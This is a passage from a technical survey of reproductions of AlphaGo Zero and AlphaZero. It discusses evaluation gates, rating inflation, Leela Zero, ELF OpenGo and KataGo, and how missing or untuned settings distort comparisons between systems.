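Another setting determines which network plays the self-play games. AlphaGo Zero used a new checkpoint for self-play only if it beat the best network so far, a test called an evaluation gate, which AlphaZero did not have. The groups that rebuilt the systems had to choose between the two designs without a published experiment comparing them.

After every 1,000 training batches, the new checkpoint played 400 games against the old one, with 1,600 rollouts per move and no random moves. According to Silver and colleagues, it replaced the old one if it won "by a margin of > 55%", a condition meant "to avoid selecting on noise alone". A literal margin of 55 percentage points would require 310 wins. Other projects took the phrase to mean a score of 55%, which is surely what DeepMind intended.

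Published descriptions of the rule differ on the exact threshold. The AlphaGo Zero paper's "> 55%" requires 221 wins in 400 games, but in the AlphaZero preprint Silver and colleagues described the same rule as "a margin of 55%". Tian and colleagues wrote "55% win rate or higher", and *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), which trains a program derived from Leela Zero, uses "at least 55%". For those two projects, 220 wins are enough.

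### How often the gate is wrong

If two networks are equally strong, the number of wins for either one in 400 games has a standard deviation of 10, so a score of 55% is two standard deviations above even. The table shows how often a new network passes, depending on its expected score against the current best. It assumes independent games without draws. The last two columns are for the gates of KataGo and Leela Chess Zero.

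| True score (Elo difference) | 221 wins of 400 | 220 wins of 400 | KataGo: 100 wins of 200 | Leela Chess Zero, March 2018: above −50 Elo in 600 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (−70) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 45% (−35) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9% | 85% |
| 48% (−14) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 31% | 99% |
| 50% (0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 52% (+14) | 11% | 12% | 74% | over 99.9% |
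| 55% (+35) | 48% | 52% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 60% (+70) | 98% | 98% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

The one-win difference between the two readings hardly matters. Under either, AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never accepts a weaker network, but it rejects about nine in ten networks that would win 52% of their games against the current one.

The three-day run produced 700 checkpoints. If all of them had been equally strong, about 14 would still have passed the gate by luck. These promotions would not harm self-play, but they would badly distort a rating based on the gate matches. Each promoted network would appear at least 37 Elo points stronger than the one it replaced, so the rating would rise by more than 500 points without any progress.

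Rejecting a slightly better checkpoint is less harmful than it appears from the table, because AlphaGo Zero kept training its latest network whether or not that network passed the evaluation. Small gains could add up until a later checkpoint passed. If each checkpoint were 10 Elo points stronger than the one before, a new network would replace the old one every 3.4 checkpoints on average. That agrees with the three or four implied by DeepMind's figure of 25,000 games per iteration.

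If each checkpoint gained only 1 point, a new network would take over about every 13 checkpoints, with an average lead of only 13 points. Repeated matches give a slightly better network many chances to pass by luck, so it can take over with a lead much smaller than 35 points. On either assumption, self-play would use a network no more than a few dozen points behind the newest. The replay buffer covers about 71 checkpoints, so it contains much older games anyway.

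### Why AlphaZero dropped the gate

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero updates a single network continually, "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete". They did not report how much computation AlphaGo Zero had used to test each new network against the best one so far, or whether dropping that test affected playing strength.

The matches added little computation. For 700 checkpoints, AlphaGo Zero needed 280,000 evaluation games, about 6% as many as the 4.9 million it played for training. Any large overhead must therefore have come from waiting, and it is unclear how much waiting there was. The AlphaGo Zero paper says training, evaluation and self-play ran "asynchronously in parallel", so self-play could continue with the old network during a match. The preprint's "waiting" may mean only that a new network could not be used until its match was over.

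"Continually" also leaves open how often the self-play workers receive a new network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a later chess run in which they received one every 1,000 training steps. AlphaGo Zero tested its checkpoints at the same interval, so AlphaZero may have kept the old schedule and left out the match.

### Facebook's comparison

Facebook's team first built the version with a gate and later switched to the version without one. Tian and colleagues call the first "synchronous (AlphaGo Zero) mode", which worked as follows:

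1. The self-play machines generate a set number of games with the current best network.
2. The training machine then runs 1,000 batches.
3. Separate evaluation machines play the new network against the best one.
4. If the new network passes, all machines abandon their unfinished games and start again with it. If it fails, the self-play machines add more games with the old network, and the training machine runs another 1,000 batches.

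In the asynchronous mode, modelled on AlphaZero, no machine waits for another and there are no evaluation machines. Self-play workers switch to each new network as it arrives, even in the middle of a game.

The asynchronous mode produced self-play games more than five times as fast on Facebook's hardware. The number of games per training batch rose by a factor of about 1.5, which the team thought helped against overfitting. Training must therefore also have run more than three times as fast.

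A drawback of the change was that one game could now contain moves by several networks. The team expected this to matter little, since the replay buffer already held games from more than 25 networks. They report confirming that the effect was mild but give no figures.

The fivefold gain probably reflects Facebook's system more than AlphaGo Zero's. A self-play game took around an hour on Facebook's GPUs, and the training machine typically finished 1,000 batches in 10 to 15 minutes, so abandoning every unfinished game after a promotion wasted a lot of work. At DeepMind's 0.4 seconds per move, a game of 250 moves takes about 100 seconds, and a checkpoint appeared roughly every six minutes. The same rule would have wasted much less of DeepMind's work, and the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't show that its workers abandoned games at all.

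Tian and colleagues then compared the two procedures directly by training a small network with each for 12 hours. These networks had 5 blocks and 64 filters (channels per layer), compared with 20 blocks and 256 filters in the main run. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the other 100 games to 0.

Even allowing for luck, a 100–0 result implies a true score above about 97%, or a lead of at least 600 Elo points. The experiment shows that Facebook's synchronous system was much worse on the same hardware, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. The AlphaZero run had no gate, but it also had no waiting or abandoned games, a higher ratio of games to batches, and far more games and batches in total. Playing five times as many games could account for the result by itself. Twelve hours of training also covers only the early phase, when networks improve fastest and extra games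 are probably most valuable.

To separate these causes, the team would have needed a third run in which self-play continued without interruption while spare machines tested each checkpoint, but they did not report one.

### The first 400 games to finish

Tian and colleagues warn that when the gate runs on many machines, counting only the games that finish first favours short games and harms training. Some machines crash and others are slow, so it is natural to start more games than necessary. In their example, 1,000 games are requested and the win rate is calculated from the first 400 results.

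Suppose the new network would win 60% of short games and 45% of long ones, and half of all games are short. Its true score is 52.5%, so it should pass the gate about 15% of the time. But if all 1,000 games start together and the gate counts only the first 400 to finish, those games are all short. The measured score is then about 60%, and the network passes 98% of the time. A network that would win 45% of short games and 60% of long ones is just as strong but would almost always fail.

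The gate would therefore select networks that win quickly, even if they have become worse at long endgames. Resignation strengthens this effect because it ends one-sided games early while close ones continue.

The server can avoid the bias by choosing the 400 games in advance and waiting for all of them. If a machine fails, the server has to replay that game instead of substituting another that has already finished. But then the decision has to wait for the slowest games, which is a particular problem in a system that waits for the result. Facebook's server handled such failures in a way that kept the matches unbiased, but Tian and colleagues do not report how large the bias would otherwise have been.

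### What the other projects chose

Leela Zero's developers already used a 55% gate when the AlphaZero preprint appeared, and they kept it. They used a sequential test, which stops a match once the results so far are strong enough evidence to accept or reject the new network, so they did not always play exactly 400 games.

In *LZ's progression*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a member copied two results from August 2019 from the project's website, both listed for the same pair of networks. One match passed with 55.1% after 708 games, and the other failed with 54.0% after 923. Each score has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference.

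KataGo has a much looser gate. Wu requires a candidate to win at least 100 of 200 games, so an equally strong network passes slightly more than half the time and a slightly weaker one often passes too. The gate mainly blocks candidates that are much weaker than the current network. KataGo also averages several recent snapshots of the network to form each candidate, which smooths out some of the variation between checkpoints.

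KataGo's gating matches used only 300 search nodes per move, later 400, and ran on 2 of at most 28 GPUs. This let Wu keep the gate without the stoppages Facebook had experienced. Wu did not publish a comparison run without the gate, so KataGo's strength shows that training can be efficient with a gate, but not that the gate helps.

Leela Chess Zero began with a 55% gate and relaxed it in March 2018. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, announced that a new network could replace the old one even if it was up to 50 Elo points weaker. Linscott called this "basically 'always-promote'" with a safeguard against large regressions.

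The forum thread that followed contains most of the arguments on both sides. Supporters wanted new networks to play games soon, so that the search could expose their mistakes and training could correct them. A network that looked slightly weaker might have learned something that would help later. One contributor, jkiliani, also correctly pointed out that a measured loss of 18 points was within the noise, since matches had about 600 games, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 28 points.

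Lyudmil Antonov, a statistician, objected that weaker networks would introduce bad habits that were hard to undo. Antonov pointed to the project's rating graph, which showed three long dips after the change and no net progress over about 30 networks.

Michel Van den Bergh replied that the graph could not settle the question, because the project used the same matches to select networks and to measure their progress. The matches also repeated only a few openings, so rating differences could not be reliably added together. Network 92 was 130 points below network 83 on the graph, but it scored 20 points better in a direct match. Another member then ran 64 games from varied openings and found network 94 about 40 points worse than network 83, with a standard error of around 43 points.

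On 7 April Linscott lowered the limit again, to −150 points, explaining that the matches usually used only one opening and were unrepresentative. At that level the gate could reject only broken networks, which one forum member thought was its only useful purpose.

Minigo promoted every new network in its early runs, which left it exposed to failures like run v5, where the networks lost nearly all their gains. Requiring each new network to beat the old one would have kept the damaged networks from generating games, but it would not have corrected the training that damaged them. The code may have changed later, since *RL-Scope* (2021), a study of where reinforcement-learning programs spend their time, describes a Minigo loop with a 100-game match after every 2,000 self-play games. *MiniZero* follows AlphaZero and always uses the latest network.

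### Testing the gate by itself

The closest thing to a separate test of the gate is a 2019 sweep on 6-by-6 Othello, in which Wang and colleagues varied the required score and the number of match games, with one training run for each value. Among thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, 60% gave the best Elo rating and 70% slowed learning. The number of match games made no clear difference to strength, but increasing it from 20 to 100 lengthened the run from 33.5 to 57.4 hours.

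A 70% threshold over their default of 40 games is very strict, since a network with a true score of 55% would pass only about 4% of the time. A rejection also does more harm in their program than in AlphaGo Zero. The program discards the rejected network and starts the next round of training from the last accepted one, so small gains cannot build up across rejections. The result is therefore weak evidence about a 55% gate in a program that keeps training a network whether or not it passes.

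In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) judged win-rate thresholds of 50% and 60% both acceptable. They then removed the gate from a larger set of experiments to save time, but did not compare otherwise identical runs with and without it.

West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, built both kinds of training loop for Racing Kings, a chess variant in which the players race their kings across the board. Their gate stops a match as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the new network's score lies entirely above or below 50%. If the match is still undecided after about 400 games, the old network stays. A new network needs to score roughly 55% to pass at that point, so the rule resembles DeepMind's but can end a match earlier. They acknowledge that the test's confidence is no longer exactly 95% because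 they check the interval repeatedly.

West and colleagues studied whether a program learns faster if it first trains only on the later parts of games. It did, with and without the gate, but they did not compare the gated and ungated training loops.

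## Did the reproductions reach the reported strength?

The rebuilt programs became strong players even though their builders had to guess the unspecified hyperparameters, and some beat top professionals. It is harder to tell whether any of them became as strong as AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, because nobody outside DeepMind could play against the originals. The table lists what each project spent and how well its program played.

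| Program | Hardware and training time | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, prototype (April 2018) | No exact cost published | 20–0 against four professionals; 980–18 against Leela Zero |
| ELF OpenGo, final network | 2,000 GPUs for 16 days | 60% against the prototype at the end of training |
| Minigo, run v9 (July 2018) | About 600 TPUs for two weeks | Beat the professionals who tried it; lost to Leela Zero |
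| Minigo, workshop paper (2019) | 800 TPUs for ten days | About even with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers, several years | Lost to ELF's prototype in 2018; later networks overtook ELF's final network |
| Leela Chess Zero | Volunteers' computers, several months to grandmaster level | Won the TCEC Cup, a tournament for chess programs, in February 2019 |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | Won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final network |

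### Facebook's two networks

A prototype of ELF OpenGo won the games that made the program known. It played five games against each of four professionals, who were ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world at the time, and won all 20. It searched for 50 seconds a move on a single GPU, which allowed about 80,000 rollouts, while the players had unlimited time and were offered a substantial bonus for winning. Tian also lists 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals, at only 2,000 rollouts a move.

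Facebook first announced a 200–0 result against Leela Zero. The Leela Zero team pointed out that a flaw in the setup had given their program less time than intended. Tian and Zitnick (2018) corrected the post, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, the next day, after a rerun with 50 seconds for each side ended 198–2. The later paper's score of 980–18 corresponds to a lead of about 700 Elo points. Leela Zero's network had 15 blocks and the prototype's had 20, so part of the lead may come from the larger network.

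Nobody can reproduce the prototype, because its code changed during training. Facebook evaluated the documented network that followed mainly by playing it against the prototype. The new network matched the prototype after roughly 1 million of its 1.5 million batches, and Facebook AI Research (2019) reported that it ended up winning 60% of the games.

Tian and colleagues hypothesize that the final network is superhuman because the prototype beat professionals and the final network beats the prototype. This inference is safe, since the prototype beat its human opponents by a wide margin and the final network's results against two weaker versions of the prototype showed the same trend. But all the prototype versions came from the same team and method as the final network. The useful outside check came from KataGo's developer, who could download the network and play against it.

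### The other projects

Minigo's records show that a program could follow the papers closely and still fall short. In run v10, the developers thought their settings were as close to the published ones as they could make them, but the best networks remained weaker than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Only run v14, which used a different first-play value, produced a network that beat Leela Zero's network number 157. *Minigo* reports that the system could play evenly with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after ten days of training from scratch, the shortest training time among the large rebuilds. The training used 22 TPU-years of compute.

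Network 157 makes a good opponent because it was the last one before Leela Zero began to train on games played by Facebook's networks. After that, Leela Zero still learned without human games, but its strength came partly from Facebook's computers, so it was no longer an independent reproduction of AlphaGo Zero. Wu found that Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF's final one when both searched the same number of positions. This comparison favours Leela Zero, whose networks had by then grown to 40 blocks and needed about twice as much computation per position. Bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

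Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, treat Leela Chess Zero as independent confirmation of AlphaZero. They date its first win against a grandmaster to April 2018, but the article they cite is headlined "GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero", which suggests that Leela did not win the match. The TCEC Cup ten months later is stronger evidence, because the other entrants were among the best chess programs.

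In December 2018 the Leela Chess Zero developers also reported that one of their networks could beat Stockfish 9, which came out within weeks of the newest version DeepMind had tested. But the Stockfish rating in the spreadsheet behind the report is for four processor cores, and DeepMind had given it 44, so the result does not show that Leela had matched AlphaZero by then.

KataGo's results against ELF are the most carefully documented of all. Wu played three matches of 400 games on one GPU:

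- With 1,600 rollouts per move for each side, KataGo won 239 games, a lead of 69 Elo points.
- With 9 seconds per move, it won 246, a lead of 81 points.
- With 7.5 seconds per move and larger batches for ELF, it won 254, a lead of 96 points.

Each figure has a margin of about 36 points, so the three results agree with each other.

### Why nobody could check directly

Wu could determine whether KataGo was stronger than ELF by playing a few hundred games between them, because Facebook had released ELF's network. The same test against AlphaGo Zero has never been possible because DeepMind did not release its networks. Every claim that a reproduction is as strong as the original therefore relies on an indirect comparison, usually through human players or a rating scale.

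Games against humans are a poor measure of programs this strong, because the humans lose every game. A program with an 86% chance of winning each game would still win 20 in a row about one time in twenty. The ELF prototype's 20–0 record against four professionals therefore shows a lead of at least about 315 Elo points, but sets no upper limit. Tian gives the four players' ratings, which average 3,527, so the prototype was probably above 3,840 at 80,000 rollouts.

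The three-day AlphaGo Zero can be compared with human players through AlphaGo Lee, which Silver and colleagues rated at 3,739. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which by the same reasoning implies a lead of at least 600 points, or a rating above about 4,340. DeepMind's ratings should be roughly comparable with those of human players because DeepMind tied its scale to the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but the hardware and time limits differed. The human games are consistent with ELF's prototype being 500 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero, equally strong or stronger.

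The projects could also compare how well their networks predict professional players' moves, a test that needs no opponent. DeepMind's 20-block network predicted 49.0% of moves correctly and ELF's about 46%, but on different collections of games. Even on the same collection, prediction accuracy would be a weak guide to strength. A network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted 54.3% and played much worse than the self-taught one. ELF's accuracy levelled off after less than a tenth of the training, while its playing strength kept rising.

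### How self-play ratings inflate

Most projects also publish a rating curve from games between their own checkpoints, and these ratings can become implausibly high. A member of the Online Go forum reported in the *Leela Zero progress thread* that the program's self-play rating was nearly 12,000. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Leela Zero would be expected to lose only about one game in 10^17 to AlphaGo Zero.

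Part of the inflation comes from adding up the rating gains between successive checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint B scores 75% against A, and C scores 75% against B. Each score corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, so C's rating is 382 points above A's, which predicts that C will score 90% against A. If C actually scores 80%, a project that compares C directly with A would report a lead of 241 points, while one that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would report 382.

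Tian and colleagues saw this effect in their main run, where the self-play curve rose higher when they calculated it from every 25,000th batch than from every 50,000th.

Circular results cause a worse problem. If B scores 60% against A, C scores 60% against B, and A scores 60% against C, the self-play ratings of A, B and C are 0, 70 and 141, so C is rated highest even though it loses to A.

Nash averaging, which Tian and colleagues used as an alternative, avoids this. Every checkpoint plays every other, and the method finds the mixture of checkpoints that none of them can beat on average, a Nash equilibrium. It rates each checkpoint by its average result against that mixture, measured in log-odds. In the circular example, the mixture contains equal shares of A, B and C, and all three have a rating of 0. A checkpoint also can't raise its rating by beating weak predecessors, since they have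 little or no share in the mixture.

With this method, the Facebook team found that the network had become weaker at times, particularly between 300,000 and 400,000 batches, which the self-play Elo curves did not show. The method requires more games, because a full tournament among 30 checkpoints takes 435 matches, while rating them in a chain takes 29. Nash averaging also rates the checkpoints only against each other, so it can't show how strong the whole group is compared with AlphaGo Zero.

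### Which checkpoint, and how many rollouts?

Even with a perfect rating system, it would be unclear which network should represent a project. Tian and colleagues found that strength varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, against both strong and weak opponents, and that lowering the learning rate did not reduce the variation. Minigo's developers saw the same variation in run v10, where it seemed to grow as training continued.

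Facebook played checkpoints against each other and chose the one saved after 1.29 million batches, about 14 days into the run, as its final network. The team estimates that it is 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, which corresponds to a 70% score. The 60% score at the end of training corresponds to only 70 points. Both estimates can be correct if the chosen checkpoint was unusually strong, but choosing the winner of many noisy matches also tends to overstate its strength.

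These differences are as large as those researchers use to compare methods. AlphaZero led the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 78 points, and KataGo led ELF by 69 to 96. If DeepMind's checkpoints varied as much as Facebook's appear to have, choosing a different one could have changed the size of AlphaZero's lead or even reversed it.

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier researchers had warned about, but Tian describes "a lot of zig-zag" in ELF's training. The evaluation gate could explain some of the difference if DeepMind's curve shows only networks that passed it. The rating method could explain some of it too, though DeepMind also played its checkpoints against older programs with fixed ratings, which makes a long hidden decline less likely.

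The number of rollouts per move matters more than the choice of checkpoint. Tian and colleagues played their final network against itself, giving one side twice as many rollouts as the other, at levels from 800 to 25,600 rollouts per move. The side with more rollouts won 80% to 90% of its games as White, a gain of about 250 to 400 Elo points. As Black it won only 55% to 75%, a gain of 35 to 200 points, and this gain almost disappeared at the highest rollout counts.

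They suspect the reason is komi, the 7.5 points that White receives for moving second. If komi gives White an advantage, Black may be losing from the start against near-perfect play, and a deeper search can't change that. Tian's summary win rates of 85% for White and 65% for Black average 75%, or 191 Elo points, close to the team's general estimate of 200 per doubling. Since a network may have an advantage when it searches deeper than a copy of itself, the team also played the final network against the prototype and again found a gain of about 200 Elo points.

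If each doubling of rollouts adds 200 points, AlphaZero's 78-point lead over AlphaGo Zero equals the gain from about 30% more rollouts. A reproduction can therefore seem to match a published result, or fall short of it, because it runs on a faster or slower machine. DeepMind's rating of 5,185 comes from games at five seconds a move. At the speed reported for self-play, that allows about 20,000 rollouts per move, a quarter of what ELF used against the professionals. Those two doublings could raise the rating by up to 400 points, so a fair comparison has to specify the rollouts or the hardware as well as the network.

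Short matches also give imprecise estimates of strength. In one test reported in the Leela Zero thread, Facebook's second ELF network beat Leela Zero's network 160 by 18 games to 2 with equal time. That score corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points, but with 20 games the true lead could be anywhere from about 130 to 760. The poster warned that 20 games are often too few to measure a difference.

### Three meanings of "reproduced"

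People who say that AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero has been reproduced may mean that the method works, that it reaches superhuman strength, or that a reimplementation has matched the published figures. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The method clearly works. Teams with different hardware, code and settings, including Tencent with its Go program PhoenixGo, all started from random play and ended with strong programs. Minigo's first run improved even with serious errors in its network code. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that a rebuild is harder than running shared code but more convincing, because it leaves no doubt about the original idea. They are right in one respect, since a bug in DeepMind's program could not have carried over into someone else's. But the rebuilds are less independent than their number suggests, because Leela Zero trained on ELF's games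 and Minigo's developers took their first-play value from a Leela Chess Zero forum.

The claim of superhuman strength is also well supported in Go. ELF's prototype beat professionals, and the final ELF network, KataGo and the later Leela Zero networks all have results that link them to the prototype. Chess programs had been stronger than humans for years, so the relevant test was against other programs, and Leela Chess Zero had passed it by early 2019.

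"Superhuman" here describes results against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a study by the research group FAR AI, describes opponents trained to exploit one program's weaknesses. The researchers built an AlphaZero-style program that they estimated was just short of superhuman at 32,768 rollouts a move. It still lost consistently to a version of the "cyclic attack", a strategy discovered against earlier Go programs. Nobody outside DeepMind can test whether AlphaGo Zero had the same weakness.

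Nobody has shown that a reproduction matched the published figures. Tian and colleagues claim only that their network is "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks. They do not compare it with the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) rated highest. That network beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, and Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. No reproduction has played AlphaGo Master.

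The reproductions did not match the published training times. The three-day AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and AlphaZero did so after 30, according to Silver and colleagues in *Science*. ELF took nine days on 2,000 GPUs to become superhuman. Some of the difference comes from Facebook's slower hardware.

Even the total compute used for the original is uncertain. Wu puts ELF's training at 74 GPU-years and AlphaZero's Go run at 41 TPU-years. But 41 TPU-years is three days on 5,000 TPUs, and the *Science* run lasted 13 days, which would be 178 TPU-years if all the chips were busy. A team that wanted to reproduce AlphaZero's strength with the same compute would first have to decide whether to aim for 41 or 178 TPU-years.

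### Open programs in 2025 and 2026

Open programs have kept improving since these tests. KataGo's last official training run ended in June 2020, and volunteers have continued its training in a public run. In September 2026 the project reported that training was going well with new transformer-based networks. After six more years of training, KataGo is very probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero was, though its training now differs greatly from what DeepMind described.

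The leading open chess program is Stockfish, a descendant of the program that AlphaZero beat. Its developers have kept its traditional search and replaced the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network. In 2026 they reported that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and that Stockfish consistently finished first in engine championships. A 44-point gain corresponds to a score of only 56%, but most games between top programs are draws, which keeps Elo differences small. Version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost.

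## How do missing details distort comparisons between systems?

Nobody outside DeepMind can play against AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so researchers who want to show that a new method improves on them usually compare it with a reimplementation that uses guessed settings. If the guesses are poor, the reimplementation plays worse than the original, and the comparison overstates the new method's improvement.

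### How a worthless change wins 64% of its games

Suppose a team rebuilds AlphaZero with an exploration constant that costs the program 100 Elo points. The team then adds an idea of its own that does nothing. While testing the idea it tries several exploration constants and happens on the right one. The new program is now 100 points stronger than the baseline, and its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64.

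If the constant alone gives the new system a 100-point Elo lead, the system should win about 256 of 400 games, which is 5.6 standard deviations above an even result. Playing more games would only make the team more certain of the lead, without showing where it came from. A new idea that lowered the system's rating by 40 points would still appear to raise it by 60, and the system would win 59% of its games.

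Comparisons can be distorted without any dishonesty, because people naturally spend more time on their own method than on its rival. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, treats a baseline as an experimental control and calls it strong only if it was tuned with at least as much care and compute as the proposed method.

A comparison can mislead even when both programs use the same wrong setting. If a rebuild explores too little, almost any new component that adds exploration will help it, though the same component might do nothing for a program with DeepMind's exploration constant. Minigo's run v12, for example, followed the papers closely but misread ladders because of its first-play value. A researcher who used v12 as the "AlphaZero" baseline and added a technique for reading ladders would have measured a real gain, but DeepMind's first-play value already provided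 it.

Luck adds to the bias when a team tries many variants of its own method. With 100 games per variant, a score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of 20 variants that are only as strong as the baseline will score about 59% on average, which looks like a lead of 65 Elo points. The remedy is to play new games with the chosen variant. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which tests a new way of improving move probabilities on 9-by-9 Go and other tasks, does this. Its Go experiments keep the existing program's settings, sweep only the new method's two settings, and then repeat every experiment with the chosen pair. The new method still gets some tuning on the game used for the test, while the baseline uses values that its designers tuned for board games in general.

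### What DeepMind gained from tuning

A gap of 100 points is realistic. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned the program that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind first tested one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value against a fixed version of the program. Each value took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. DeepMind then switched to Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the win rates and needed only 50 games per combination of settings.

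| What DeepMind tuned | Win rate against the untuned version | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Search settings, one version before the Lee Sedol match | 63.2% | 94 |
| Search settings, another version before the match | 64.4% | 103 |
| Division of thinking time between moves | 66.5% | 119 |
| Four versions of the fast player that generated training games | 68% to 85% (calculated from Elo) | 129, 145, 285 and 300 |

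In their summary, Chen and colleagues present the 66.5% as the gain from tuning the match version. In their detailed results, it is the result for the formula that divides thinking time, which they tested against a player that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. The gains of 94 and 103 points are therefore better measures of how much search settings matter. Chen and colleagues carried the tuned values into the next version, so the gains accumulated.

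The automatic procedure chose values "very different" from those the team had set by hand. The settings depended on each other so strongly that adjusting them one at a time, or in some cases even in pairs, could not have found the best combination. Facebook's test of the exploration constant, by contrast, varied only that constant. The fast player, which had about 0.25 seconds per move, also needed very different settings from the match player, and moving from GPUs to TPUs changed the best values again. A rebuild that copies a published constant but searches for a different time, or on different hardware, may still be poorly tuned.

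DeepMind reported that it tuned AlphaGo Zero's search in the same way as the older AlphaGo's, but did not report how many points this added. The gain was probably smaller, since the older AlphaGo had extra settings to tune, such as the weight it gave to quick random games. AlphaZero led the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 78 points, less than either gain from tuning the older AlphaGo's search.

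### Eight hours against three days

Tian and colleagues called AlphaZero's speed-up over AlphaGo Zero "remarkable" and wrote that AlphaZero needed eight hours to match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. They cautioned that DeepMind had published hardware details for only one of the two systems. The comparison also uses the wrong milestone. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, a much weaker program than AlphaGo Zero, after eight hours. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to do so.

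Training hours are a poor measure of efficiency unless the number of chips is also known. DeepMind's figures imply about 1,900 self-play workers, since AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of about 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, in 72 hours. If each worker used one chip, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,900 chips for self-play. In matches, however, it ran on a machine with four TPUs, and if each self-play worker also used four, the total was about 7,600. The table shows the self-play compute that each system would have used before it overtook AlphaGo Lee.

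| System | Hours | Self-play chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, one chip per worker | 36 | about 1,900 | about 68,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, four chips per worker | 36 | about 7,600 | about 274,000 |
| AlphaZero, preprint | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| AlphaZero, *Science* | 30 | 5,000 | 150,000 |

Depending on which rows one compares, AlphaZero used a seventh of AlphaGo Zero's compute or more than twice as much. This range is rough because the arithmetic behind it may overestimate compute. For AlphaZero's 34-hour run, it gives 290,000 chip-hours for 21 million games, but 5,000 chips provide only 170,000 in that time. Either the games were much shorter than 250 moves or each chip played several games at once, and the figures for AlphaGo Zero could be too high for the same reasons.

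DeepMind also trained both programs for the same number of batches, 700,000. But AlphaZero's batches were twice as large and it learned from more than four times as many games, while AlphaGo Zero also trained on rotated and reflected boards. Silver and colleagues conclude from AlphaZero's 61% score that a general method can match one that exploits the symmetry of the board. That is true of playing strength, but the score does not show which method learns more from the same compute. Facebook's 100–0 test used equal hardware, but it compared Facebook's versions of the two training procedures.

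### What KataGo's factor of 50 measures

Wu reports that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than "comparable methods". The baseline is ELF OpenGo, which used 74 GPU-years to KataGo's 1.4. With AlphaZero as the baseline, the ratio would be 29 or 127, depending on whether its Go run took 41 or 178 TPU-years, and both figures would compare TPU-years with GPU-years, which are different units.

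Wu tried to separate the learning method from the hardware by counting network evaluations. Each evaluation was weighted by b × c² for a network with b blocks and c channels, so larger networks count for more. Wu had exact counts for KataGo but estimated ELF's from the average length of its published games and its 1,600 rollouts per move, less 20% for positions the program could look up instead of evaluating again. By this measure too, KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than ELF.

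Some of that factor may come from ELF rather than KataGo. Tian and colleagues observed that half as many batches might have given similar strength. Stopping after eight days would have used 44 GPU-years and reduced the factor to about 31. ELF also used 1,600 rollouts per move, the same as AlphaGo Zero and twice as many as AlphaZero.

Wu's own experiments allow another check. Wu removed KataGo's techniques one at a time in training runs of about two days and estimated how much longer the program then took to reach the same strength:

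- 1.37 times without varying the number of rollouts between moves
- 1.25 times without forced visits to noise moves and the matching correction of the training target
- 1.60 times without the layers that give the network information about the whole board
- 1.30 times without predicting the opponent's reply
- 1.65 times without predicting the score and who ends up owning each point
- 1.55 times without input features specific to Go and two small shortcuts for ending games

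These factors multiply to 9.1, and the four that do not depend on Go multiply to 3.6. The experiments therefore leave a factor of more than five in the 50-fold difference unexplained. Wu warns that the estimates are approximate and would probably change in a full-length run, and several techniques were still becoming more helpful when the short runs ended. The rest could also come from KataGo's smaller early networks, its other settings, or weaknesses in ELF's settings. The claim that KataGo learns far more efficiently than ELF is well supported, but the factor of 50 does not measure how much Wu's new ideas improve on AlphaZero's method.

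Wu found that KataGo had a tenfold advantage over Leela Zero in training computation. This advantage looks smaller than it was because the programs searched equal numbers of positions, even though Leela Zero's final networks were larger, and because Wu did not count the computation used to generate the Facebook games on which Leela Zero had trained. Leela Zero's early bugs make the advantage look larger. Wu also had to fill gaps in Leela Zero's published data by interpolation.

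In the large tournament behind the efficiency estimates, Wu ran ELF's network inside Leela Zero's search program, because the two projects' networks are compatible. Playing with another program's settings could have put ELF at a disadvantage. Because Facebook had released its code, Wu could test this by using ELF's own program in the three direct matches. KataGo won those too, at equal rollouts and at equal time.

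### AlphaZero's two matches against Stockfish

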